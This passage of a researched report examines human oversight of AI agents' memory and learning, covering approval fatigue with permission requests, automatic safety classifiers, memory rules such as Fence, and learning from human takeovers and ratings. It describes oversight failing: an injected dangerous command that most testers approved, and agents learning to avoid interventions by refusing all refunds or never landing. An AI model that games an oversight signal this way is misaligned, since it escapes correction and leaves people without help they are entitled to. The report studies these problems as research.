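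In the lamp example, the fourth kind of prompt might read: "This lesson comes from one refund, for a parcel the customer had signed for. If you approve it, the agent will use it for all refund requests." This would give the manager a reason to object, which the original sentence did not. But a program has to write that summary, and the summary may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues haven't tested whether people notice incorrect summaries. They point to an earlier experiment in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also gave them false confidence.

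### How carefully people approve

Better prompts help only if people read them. No published study seems to have measured how carefully people review pending memories, so the evidence comes from requests to approve actions and from reviews of AI-written code.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

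The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people, but the difference fits the idea that repetition dulls attention.

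The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. Still, the experiment is the most direct test of whether people notice a bad item among many good ones.

People describe their own behaviour more favourably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who checked each request called it exhausting. People said they paid more attention to requests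 that were unexpected or that would write or delete something. A pending memory seldom looks alarming, so people may check it less carefully.

The way people supervise an agent can change as they gain experience with it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new Claude Code users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That strategy suits coding better than memory, because a wrong memory may cause no visible trouble until weeks after the agent stores it.

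Code review is perhaps the closest comparison, because the reviewer judges text that will stay in a project and affect later work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, with 11,429 reviews over seven months. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. When they divided the reviews into tenths by experience, the number of comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last.

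Reviewers could have become more approving because the code improved, since the agents were updated during this period and the researchers had no direct measure of quality. Yu and colleagues think habit is the better explanation. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to write fewer comments, and approvals of human-written changes in the same projects didn't rise. But good code needs fewer comments too, so it's unclear from the data whether reviewers trusted the agents more or paid less attention. About half the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

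A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion with too little checking. Unlike fatigue, which builds up over many requests, automation bias can affect the first one. For instance, a fluent draft may lead the manager to assume it has already been checked.

It isn't clear how well these findings carry over to memory. A permission request often holds up the work, which pressures people to approve it, whereas a pending memory can usually wait. But a developer who approves a bad command may see the damage within seconds and learn from it. The manager who approves the lesson about refunds gets no such warning, and may never connect a rise in refunds with a sentence approved in March.

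### Asking less often, or asking better

An obvious remedy for fatigue is to ask fewer questions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 pass for an airport lounge or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to approve every action. For another group of 44, a language model had already let through eight actions that the task required, so they saw only ten requests, including all seven that went too far. (A third group set rules in advance.)

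With fewer requests, people weren't any stricter. They approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve everything. Yan doesn't report a statistical test of this difference, so it may be chance. The average time people spent deciding fell from 142 to 120 seconds. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment can't show whether fewer questions would help people who face hundreds. Even rested people approved many actions they never requested, perhaps because the actions seemed useful. Several pending memories could seem useful too.

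A system can also collect approval requests and present them together. Augment Code's summary line has a counter for pending memories, so a user could leave several and review them together. Nobody seems to have measured whether people catch more bad memories this way. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task instead of only at the end. This preference counts against saving everything for one long review.

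Some evidence suggests that people examine larger units more critically. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for single permissions. A plan shows what the agent is trying to do, which a single command often doesn't. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't mean that they find more errors. A batch of unrelated memories would also lack the coherence of a plan. Grouping the drafts by subject might work better, so that the manager sees all the drafts about refunds together with the entries already in the store.

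Showing the differences between old and new text would help especially when a draft replaces an existing memory. If the store contains "Check the courier's record before refunding" and the draft would replace it with "Refund missing parcels quickly", the manager can see which safeguard would disappear. The survey of approval prompts, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, counts these previews among the most informative displays but reports that products use them mainly for file edits. The survey judges how much a preview reveals but doesn't measure how many mistakes people catch with it, and the effect on memory approval remains unmeasured.

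Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, having a second person look at long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside later defects, but they didn't test any of these measures. A company could also adapt the method of Anthropic's experiment and occasionally add a known bad memory to the queue to check whether reviewers are still reading.

The most ambitious reply is to have software decide most cases and ask people only about the important ones. In May 2026, the survey found no product that adjusted its questions to the risk in this way. Claude Code's default since August comes close. A program called a classifier checks whether each action is acceptable or risky. When it blocks one, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user.

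In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. The testers caught only six commands that it missed. Anthropic also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own settings, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

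For memory, it is harder to tell which items are important. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous, but the harmful preferences in the tests by Dabas and colleagues looked harmless. A filter based on obvious risk would probably not have flagged them for approval.

Models also have trouble recognising when to ask. Li and colleagues tested two Claude models and two small open models, each with three kinds of instructions. In 12 of the test cases, the right choice was to ask the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 with a set of written rules did best, choosing to ask in nine of them. Qwen3.5-9B, with only short definitions of the four actions, never asked and chose to store seven of the 12 memories permanently. Newer models may do better, and 12 cases are few. But if an agent like Qwen3.5-9B had decided which memories to send for approval, it would have stored those seven without anyone seeing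 them.

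## Setting rules in advance for what may be remembered

A person who doesn't want to judge every draft memory can set one rule for a whole class of them. The shop's rule against storing lessons about when to pay out, for example, lets the manager decide when there is time to check the refund policy, rather than after reviewing dozens of drafts that day.

A gate of this kind has two parts. A classifier works out which kinds of information a candidate contains, and the person's rule says which kinds to keep out. If *D(u)* is the set of kinds that the classifier finds in candidate *u*, and *P* is the set that the person has forbidden, the simplest version is

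$$g(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D(u) \cap P = \varnothing \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where 1 means that the candidate may enter the store. The person controls only *P*, so the gate can fail even if they choose it well. "Quick refunds lead to top ratings" doesn't tell anyone to pay, and a weak classifier might file it under customer satisfaction and let it through.

### What people want an AI to forget

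*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Fence, a gate like this for personal assistants. Users of today's assistants can turn memory off, delete memories one by one, or open a temporary chat that leaves no memory. A temporary chat helps only people who choose it before they start typing, and many realise too late that they have said something they don't want kept. Some people surveyed for the study had typed while distressed, drunk or short of sleep.

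The survey was meant to find out which kinds of information a rule should cover. The 146 participants, all in the United States, described 179 real incidents in which they had wanted a conversational AI to forget something. All had used conversational AI for at least a month. Three researchers separately coded the same 30 incidents by the kind of information involved, then merged their codes into 14 categories. Two researchers sorted the rest and added a fifteenth category, stigmatised or taboo activities. No new category appeared after the first 96 people, although 50 more took part. When the two researchers then coded the incidents independently, their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

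Several categories resemble the ones in privacy law, such as health, ethnic background, and religious or political beliefs. Others seldom appear in such lists, including negative self-image, emotional vulnerability, and tensions with people outside the family. People may also want an assistant to remember some facts about a topic but not others. Someone may be happy for it to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed.

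Everyone in the survey had wanted an AI to forget something, so the survey can't show how common that wish is. It also misses anything an AI remembered without people noticing.

When a user sets up Fence, all 15 categories are selected for protection, and the user clears the ones that the assistant may remember. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks incoming messages. If it detects a protected category, Fence keeps the whole conversation out of memory, although the assistant can still use what the user wrote in its replies. The conversation also disappears from the chat history, by default after 24 hours. A banner names the detected categories and lets the user keep the conversation in the history or also allow it into memory.

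### Fence compared with inspecting and deleting

Fifteen people tried Fence and an ordinary assistant in hour-long video sessions. All of them used AI at least weekly and had wanted an assistant not to keep something. The researchers wrote each person a fictional scenario based on their own experience, so that nobody had to repeat the real disclosure. Participants sent the same prepared message in both versions, then imagined not wanting the information kept. The order of the versions varied. Both let participants inspect and delete memories, and Fence also had the standing rules.

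| Measure | Median, ordinary version | Median, Fence | Rated Fence higher / same / lower | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the system remembers and why | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 / 2 / 1 | 0.028 |
| Trust | 3 | 4 | 10 / 3 / 2 | 0.036 |
| Usability | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 / 2 / 3 | 0.038 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 2 / 6 / 7 | 0.288 |

The measures use different scales, and Xu and colleagues adjusted the *p*-values for four comparisons. The first three differences are statistically significant, but the drop in effort is not.

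The questionnaire had no scale for control, so the evidence about control comes from participants' behavior and interviews. In the ordinary version, only three of the 15 participants found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget, and two deleted the conversation. One participant asked it to forget a phone number and then tested whether it had. The assistant replied that it didn't remember, but the number was still on the screen, and the participant didn't believe the reply. With Fence, participants said they could predict what would happen to information they disclosed later. They also liked that the rule took effect before anything reached memory, so they had nothing to clean up.

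In the interviews, people said that Fence spared them some monitoring but gave them new decisions to make, such as which categories to protect and when to make an exception. An hour is too short to test whether the rules save effort overall, because people do all the setup in that time but avoid almost none of the deleting that the rules might save them over a year.

The session was also too short to show whether people would later miss something useful that the assistant had forgotten. The task never required a memory from a protected conversation, so it could hardly have revealed a loss of usefulness. Xu and colleagues nonetheless infer that protection didn't make Fence less useful in these situations, because participants rated its capabilities as better suited to their needs. The task was also built around a disclosure that the participant wanted forgotten, which favours Fence. The higher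 trust shows how people react to a visible rule, but it doesn't measure whether the rule worked.

### How well software applies a category

Xu and colleagues tested the classifier separately on 1,300 messages. Three researchers judged whether each message belonged to each of the 15 categories, and the majority judgment counted as correct. Qwen3.5-9B found 81.7% of the correct labels, and 68.2% of the labels it assigned were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a larger commercial model, found 94.4% of the correct labels, but only 66.4% of the labels it assigned were correct.

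A missed label can let protected information into memory (a false accept), while a wrong label can keep harmless information out (a false reject). Because Fence withholds whole conversations, one wrong label may also keep everything else in that chat out of memory. Not every error has these effects, because a message often belongs to more than one protected category and any one of them triggers the rule.

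A better model won't remove all the errors. The larger model did no better than the small one on cases where the three researchers had disagreed, such as whether a severe injury at work counts as an "adverse life event". The rule itself is vague in such cases, and whoever wrote it would have to say what they meant.

People also objected to decisions that followed the rule correctly. One pointed out that a fictional character's trauma fits the category, although a novelist would want the assistant to remember it for the next chapter. Another noticed that "personal identifying information" could belong to someone other than the user. Long chats were also a problem, because a single sensitive message could exclude months of unrelated work. Xu and colleagues add the case of a user who wants the assistant to forget health information in general but remember an allergy. They suggest setting rules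 for whole categories, with easy exceptions, and protecting single pieces of information when withholding the whole conversation would lose too much.

The manager's rule about payouts also blocks the note about checking signatures, which the manager would want to keep. If the software drops candidates silently, the manager can't notice the mistake. A list of recent rejections, with the rule that caused each one, would let the manager find the note and add an exception.

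### Rules for using, ignoring or asking

A rule can also apply later, when the agent has retrieved a memory, knows the situation, and is about to act. *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited how well models choose between using the memory, ignoring it, updating it because newer information has replaced it, and asking the user.

The test had 40 scenarios, each with four versions that called for different choices. For example, one scenario has the agent choose a seat for Jordan's flight. In one version, an earlier and a later note both give an aisle seat, so the agent should use the memory. The other three versions keep the same request and change only the notes, so a model can't get the answer from the request alone. Two people who hadn't seen the intended answers matched all 160 of them.

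Llama-3.3-70B made the right choice 44.0% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 54.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Each model saw every case three times, so it should have asked on 120 occasions. From the percentages that Chen and colleagues report, Llama asked on 18 of those occasions and GPT-OSS on 13. Llama also asked about 33 unnecessary questions, and GPT-OSS about 40. Both models asked too seldom, and most of their questions were unnecessary. Telling them to ask more often could add interruptions without catching the unclear cases.

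Accuracy rose slightly, to 53.1% for Llama and 59.8% for GPT-OSS, when the prompt also defined four conditions a memory can be in, such as current or superseded. But these definitions closely paraphrased the four choices, so they may have given away part of the answer. Requiring the model to name the condition before choosing brought no reliable improvement, and it made Llama almost stop asking useful questions, leaving one in 120. Even when given the correct condition, Llama chose correctly only 52.7% of the time and GPT-OSS 65.0%.

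The models are old and the cases are artificial, but the results fit those of Li and colleagues, who found that a newer small model never asked. Software seems to recognise that a message concerns health more easily than that a memory doesn't settle the matter at hand, although no study has compared the two tasks on the same model.

Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that asks too much may frustrate people and push work onto them, while one that asks too little may act on outdated or irrelevant preferences. They didn't measure how either error affects users. They recommend scoring both kinds of error, since counting questions alone isn't very informative.

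### Whether people can know what will be useful

People know best what they want an AI to forget. But a rule about what to keep depends on predicting what the AI will need, and it is less clear that people can do this well.

An early forum post, *ALBA requires incremental design of good long-term memory systems*, treats deciding what to store as an AI safety problem. ALBA is researcher Paul Christiano's scheme for building aligned systems in stages, with people using each system to help them oversee a stronger one. Operators score what the system does in each episode, a limited stretch of work. When the system saves information for later episodes, the operators have to score that too, which means judging how useful the information will be before anyone has used it.

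For observations such as a robot's photographs, the post suggests storing everything. That's impossible for the results of computations, because the system would first have to run every possible computation. Somebody has to choose which ones to run, and the best choice may depend on how the learner thinks. Two students preparing for the same exam read different things and work through them differently, so one might get little from the other's work. In the worst case, operators could choose well only if they already understood how to design the system's mind. Christiano proposed ALBA so that people wouldn't have to solve that problem first.

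The post also gives reasons for optimism. Books work as a shared memory for very different people, although they are less efficient than personal notes. If operators can't tell which learner design they will end up with, they can store what each design would need, though this takes more resources. They can also start with weak systems, whose needs are easier to judge, and use those to help decide what stronger systems should store. The post still calls this one of the "most magic" parts of ALBA and a good guess for where most of the alignment problem might be hidden in the scheme.

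Developers could instead train the system to choose its memories by rewarding it when those memories later help. According to the post, this doesn't change the problem much, because such training can only count results within a limited period. Someone still has to judge information that matters after that, and people have to oversee longer stretches of work at a time.

The worst case is less likely with today's agents because they write notes in ordinary language, which a person or another model can read. A model may still be better than its operator at choosing which notes will help it, and this can be tested.

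### Telling a model what to write down

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes experiments in which the company's Claude models kept notes for themselves. In one, a model answered a series of questions by searching a database. After each attempt, it received the correct answer and could write notes. The next question began in a new session, with only the notes carried over.

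Memory notes raised the average reward of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838 and that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833, according to a Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026). The models had to work out for themselves what to write in the notes.

Anthropic then tried rules for the notes, one at a time. According to 机器之心's Chinese report on the experiments, *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 both lost most of their gains from memory when they were told to record only failures. Without that rule, telling them that they had a memory folder had been enough to produce the gains.

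Opus 5's usual notes suggest what was wrong with recording only failures, a rule that a manager might well have proposed. Most of the notes contained a rule for answering questions, the model's evidence for that rule, the answer to an earlier question, and warnings about pitfalls. A model that writes only about its failures would keep the warnings but probably lose much of what it had confirmed by answering correctly.

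Another instruction nearly doubled the score of an older model, Sonnet 4.6. The model often didn't open its notes, and it wrote down guesses about its mistakes without checking them. Anthropic told it to read the notes before answering and to test its hypotheses explicitly. This instruction covered how to use memory but left the choice of what to store to the model. The newer Sonnet 5 had less to gain because it read its notes first about nine times in ten without being told to.

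Anthropic also had models play *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game in which players earn badges. 机器之心 compares the notes of two of them after about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. It kept a separate file for every battle, object and character it came across. The files kept going out of date as the game changed, so it spent more and more of its effort maintaining them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game.

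Fable 5 had won four badges and had nine files in two folders, plus a summary file at the top. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) counts ten files because it includes the summary. Fable 5 recorded plans, routes and strategies that would otherwise have been lost, but not its money or position, which the screen shows. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, it changed the rhythm of its button presses and immediately caught one. It then noted that it should change the rhythm after three failures. That note may be wrong, because it is based on only one catch.

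The difference in badges is also weak evidence about notes, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model in general and would presumably have played better with any memory. Its notes do show that a recent model can be selective without a person's rule, although leaving the selection to the model can also go wrong. In another run, Claude went back to an earlier part of the route three times because of a wrong note about where a building stood. It never reached the next city in that run, but it did in a separate test with the note corrected.

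Anthropic now gives its leading models only simple guidance, which is to write a note when someone asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping. The experiments support this approach for the models and tasks they covered. They don't show that every rule about usefulness does harm, since recording only failures may simply have been a bad rule.

Some other results favour rules. In the Continual-ARC benchmark, an agent solves small grid puzzles that return later with new inputs, so remembering the method saves effort but remembering the answer does not. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post apparently written by an AI agent, summarises the benchmark's paper. It reports that three agents saved almost no effort on returning puzzles when they chose what to keep. One of them retrieved its notes nearly every time, but the notes held only general advice. When the researchers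 told the agents to keep one working program for each puzzle, they saved between 17% and 62% of the effort that memory could have saved.

The people who wrote that rule knew that the same puzzles would come back. The agents may not have realised how much this mattered, just as an agent in the shop can't know that the courier will change in January unless someone tells it. Anthropic found something similar when Claude built a set of linked notes about a company's contracts. The instructions hadn't mentioned that the clauses were important, and a legal briefing based on the notes covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude reviewed its failures and rewrote the instructions to give each contract its own page, with the clauses quoted word for word. Coverage improved, perhaps partly because the new instructions also stopped several agents from overwriting one another's work.

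A rule about what will be useful to remember is most likely to help when its author has information about future work that the model lacks. Otherwise, the author has to predict what will be useful just as the model would, often with less information about which tasks are hard for the model.

### Rules about privacy and permission

None of these experiments included anything that a person wanted kept out of memory. The database answers and Pokémon strategies were harmless, and remembering whatever helped with the next task raised the scores. An agent might do better by remembering that a customer answers mail slowly because of an illness, but the customer might still object to it keeping that information.

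A permission rule can be right even if it makes the agent less effective. The shop's manager forbids the agent from remembering lessons about payouts because the shop wants to decide when to refund money, and the agent's ratings may suffer. The rule would still be necessary with a better model, because a model that could predict perfectly which memories would raise its ratings would still have no authority to adopt a new refund policy.

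The two kinds of rule can work together. In the formula above, a result of 1 only permits storage, and the model can then choose among the permitted candidates. Fence does roughly this, leaving ordinary conversations eligible for memory while a separate program selects what to store from them. The shop could likewise forbid lessons about payouts and let the agent decide which delivery problems to note.

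The company that runs the assistant often decides what to forbid. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a setting that keeps topics such as health, religion and politics out of Claude's memory. According to Xu and colleagues, its public documentation doesn't name several of the categories their survey found, such as negative self-image. OpenAI lets ChatGPT save information it identifies as useful, which can include sensitive information, and recommends temporary chats to people who don't want that.

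Designers still influence users' choices through the default settings. Fence selects all 15 categories at the start, and four of the 15 participants protected every one. They may have wanted that, or they may have accepted the default. Some participants said they would rather have too much protection than too little, because they could add a missing memory later but couldn't be sure of undoing an unwanted one.

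Users also need a way to check that the software follows their rules. An assistant's statement that it has forgotten something is poor evidence, since the model can be wrong about what is stored. Xu and colleagues want the software around the model to record what triggered a rule, which category applied and what happened to the information. They also want companies to tell users when the rules change.

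Assistants increasingly read people's email, calendars and files, so a rule that covers only what the user types is not enough. For example, Fence could keep a diagnosis out of memory when the user types it, but the assistant could later store it from a hospital's appointment letter. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend applying the same rule to everything that might be stored, whatever its source, and keeping a link to the source so that people can check it again if the rule changes.

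## Letting ratings and corrections choose what is learned

People who write rules have to describe in advance what an AI should learn, but it is often easier to recognise a mistake after seeing it. Feedback-based selection therefore lets people's reactions decide what the AI learns from. When the colleague in accounts reverses the payment for the lamp, the reversal can mark the whole conversation as a bad example, without anyone having to read a draft memory or think of a category to forbid.

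People can react by taking over the task or by rating the result. Researchers have studied takeovers mainly in robots, where it is easy to count how often a task succeeds.

### Taking over from a robot

The simplest way to teach a robot by example is behavioural cloning. An expert does the task, and a model learns to choose the expert's action in each situation. Small errors add up. A car that drifts towards the verge reaches a position the expert was never in, so it has no example of how to get back, and it drifts further. An algorithm from 2011 called DAgger has the expert supply the right actions for situations the learner gets into. But at every moment, a weighted coin toss decides whether the car carries out the expert's action or the learner's. When the learner's action is chosen, a human driver who turns the wheel feels no response and tends to overcorrect, which makes the recorded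 actions worse examples.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, gave the switch to the person. HG stands for "human-gated", and the gate is the expert's decision to take the wheel:

$$g(x_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_t \notin \mathcal{P} \\ 0 & \text{if } x_t \in \mathcal{P} \end{cases}$$

$$\pi_i(x_t) = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \big(1 - g(x_t)\big)\,\pi_{N_i}(o_t)$$

Here *x* is the situation at time *t*, and *P* is the set of situations that the expert considers safe. While the car stays in *P*, the novice model π_N drives using its sensor observations, *o*. When the car leaves *P*, the expert π_H takes over until the car is safe again. The software records only the expert's actions during these recoveries. After each round of driving, it adds them to the earlier examples and trains the next novice on all of them.

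The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. The novice started with 10,000 recorded actions from ordinary driving, and each of five rounds added about 2,000 more. In a simulator, the human-gated novice learned faster and more steadily than novices trained with DAgger or behavioural cloning. The researchers also tested the novices in a real car with simulated obstacles. The human-gated novice had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger novice had one collision and left the road once, while the behavioural cloning novice had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues consider this test too small to be statistically meaningful. They also warn against using the method where a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

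The timing of the takeovers also helped identify situations where the novice was more likely to collide. The novice was a group of neural networks, and the researchers measured how much the networks disagreed each time the expert took the wheel. They set a threshold by averaging the most recent quarter of these values. In the simulator, the finished novice collided 12 times as often when it started in a situation where disagreement was above the threshold as when it started below it.

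HG-DAgger throws away everything the novice did without help. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, kept most of it but gave each kind of action a different weight. Their system, Sirius, has a person watch a robot arm and take over when it seems about to fail. If *P(c)* is the share of actions of kind *c* in the recorded data, and *P\*(c)* is the share the designers want in training, each action gets the weight

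$$w(c) = \frac{P^{*}(c)}{P(c)}$$

The designers weighted the training data so that human takeovers made up half of it and the robot's actions just before a takeover counted for nothing. The first column of figures below is invented, and the other columns are calculated from these rules.

| Kind of action | Share recorded | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | 20% | 20% | 1 |
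| Human takeover | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot, just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot, at other times | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

The operator took about two seconds to react, and the 15 actions the robot could take in that time probably include the mistake. Sirius beat the best earlier methods by 8% on two simulated tasks and by 27% on two tasks with real hardware. The tasks included inserting gears and packing coffee pods. Performance fell when the researchers removed the special treatment of any one kind of action.

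They also tested which runs to discard when storage is full. In the two simulated tasks, they kept only 500 runs, 15% of the total in one task and 30% in the other. They tried discarding the oldest runs, the newest, random ones, those with the most takeovers and those with the fewest. Only discarding the runs with the fewest takeovers matched or beat keeping everything, and the robot then learned in half as many passes through the data. A run with a takeover contains a difficult situation and a way out of it, while many runs without one are probably alike. However, each task had only one operator, so the results may reflect that person's skill and caution.

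In the shop, the same approach would mean ignoring the agent's last few messages before the manager takes over a conversation and training heavily on what the manager writes. The reversal from accounts is harder to use because it may come a week later, and a fixed window of 15 actions wouldn't reach back to when the agent failed to check the signature.

### When the correction is a poor example

The company Physical Intelligence trained a robot model on the model's own attempts and experts' corrections. According to *π*0.6* (2025), the method more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The model folds laundry in real homes and makes espresso.

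But people don't always correct well. *ROVE* (2026), a study from XPENG Robotics and several universities, used a humanoid robot with 50 controllable values for its body and hands. The robot copies the movements of an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. Just after taking over, even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or need time to adapt to the robot's posture. When the researchers trained the robot on all of these actions, as HG-DAgger does, it learned to hesitate and did worse on both test tasks than a robot trained only on demonstrations.

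*ROVE* therefore splits each takeover at the point where the operator starts to make steady progress. The software applies a large penalty there, as if the task had failed, so that the fumbling before it is scored as leading to failure. A second model learns from these scores, and from videos of people doing the tasks, to estimate how promising each situation is. The software then labels the 30% of actions with the best estimated effect as good and the rest as bad, regardless of who performed them. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

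The position of the penalty seems to matter. When the researchers moved it to the start of the takeover and left the other settings alone, success at the whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%. Each position was tested 20 times, so the difference is only three attempts.

A correction can also be reliable in some respects and arbitrary in others. In *BEE* (2026), a model predicts how a person would correct a robot's action and how much such corrections vary. The robot stays close to the person's choice where corrections agree and has more freedom where they differ. If three managers all check the courier's record but apologise in different words, an agent should learn to check the record and can word the apology its own way.

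All this still takes someone's time, and Sirius needs one person watching each robot. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, built a successor that compares a robot's run with recorded demonstrations and alerts a person when the run no longer resembles any of them. The robot goes back to an earlier position, a person puts the objects back in place, and an operator takes over. On real tasks such as pouring marbles and folding a towel, ARMADA raised the success rate by an average of 25.9 percentage points over three rounds, more than four times the gain from Sirius. The share of human control fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius.

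Much of the gain came from going back a few steps, since the robot improved less without it. The detector was right in nearly 95% of cases on average, though in a separate comparison it caught only 78% of failures at hanging up a mug. It sometimes flagged slow but successful attempts as failures, and it could be late to detect subtle failures. When it misses a failure, nobody is called in to correct the robot.

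### What silence means

When a person doesn't take over from the robot, they may approve of what it is doing or may not be watching. HG-DAgger avoids having to guess by recording nothing during these periods. Sirius treats the robot's actions during them as moderately good examples. Some other methods penalise the robot whenever a person steps in, so that it learns to avoid interventions.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, worked out when that goal is enough. Let φ(*s*, *a*) be the chance that the supervisor steps in when the robot takes action *a* in situation *s*. The robot looks for a way of acting, π, that minimises the average

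$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi}\big[\phi(s,a)\big]$$

If the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best action, only the best behaviour avoids all interventions. But if the supervisor steps in only to prevent one particular accident, many behaviours avoid intervention, including useless ones. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated spacecraft when it came down too fast near the ground. The task was to land, but a program trained only to avoid interventions learned to stay away from the ground.

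An agent in the shop could do the same. The colleague in accounts reverses improper refunds, but an improper refusal never appears in the accounts. An agent that learns to avoid reversals could therefore refuse every refund.

Pronovost and colleagues propose also penalising the program for moving away from its original behaviour, π₀:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

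The term *D* measures how far the new choice of actions differs from the old one, ω sets the weight of this difference, and γ discounts later steps. The original program already has some landing skill, so the new one keeps that skill and changes mainly what led to interventions. The new program learned to land, and it coped better when the supervisor reacted late, or sometimes stepped in without reason or failed to step in. The method works only if the original behaviour contains useful knowledge. When the researchers started from a program that had learned only to avoid interventions, it hardly improved.

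Their supervisors were programs, so the tests don't cover what happens when a person gets bored. In the experiment with Claude Code, most testers let a dangerous command through, which is a reason not to count human silence as approval. *MILE* (2025) tries to learn from silence by modelling how a person decides whether to step in, instead of giving all undisturbed actions a fixed weight. Such a model still has to allow for the possibility that nobody was watching.

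### Ratings as a filter or a weight

Users of a chatbot or an online shop seldom take over. They press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, edit the answer, ask again in other words, or leave. Developers can turn these reactions into training with a formula much like the one behind Sirius:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i w(r_i)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

In each example, *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is the AI's reply and *r* is the user's rating. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the loss small, which makes replies with a large *w* more likely. A developer can use ratings as a filter by setting *w* to 1 for replies rated above some threshold and 0 for the rest. A developer can also weight by rating by letting *w* rise with *r*, so that a four-star conversation counts for less than a five-star one. Reinforcement learning can also use a bad rating to make a reply less likely.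 For text memories, the shop could store only lessons from highly rated conversations. Whether the shop trains the weights or stores text memories, the five-star lamp conversation would count as one of the best.

Few users rate replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined a software developers' chat tool that had thumb buttons beside every reply. Users pressed them on about 200 turns, or 0.6% of all turns, and in 2% of conversations.

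People who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. An appendix to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, examines ratings from October and November 2024, about three-quarters of which were positive. It warns that users choose whether to rate and that the conversations they rate may differ from typical ones. In the shop, customers who get their money may well be more likely to leave a rating than those who are correctly refused. Filtering by ratings would then favor generous responses even if every rating were sincere.

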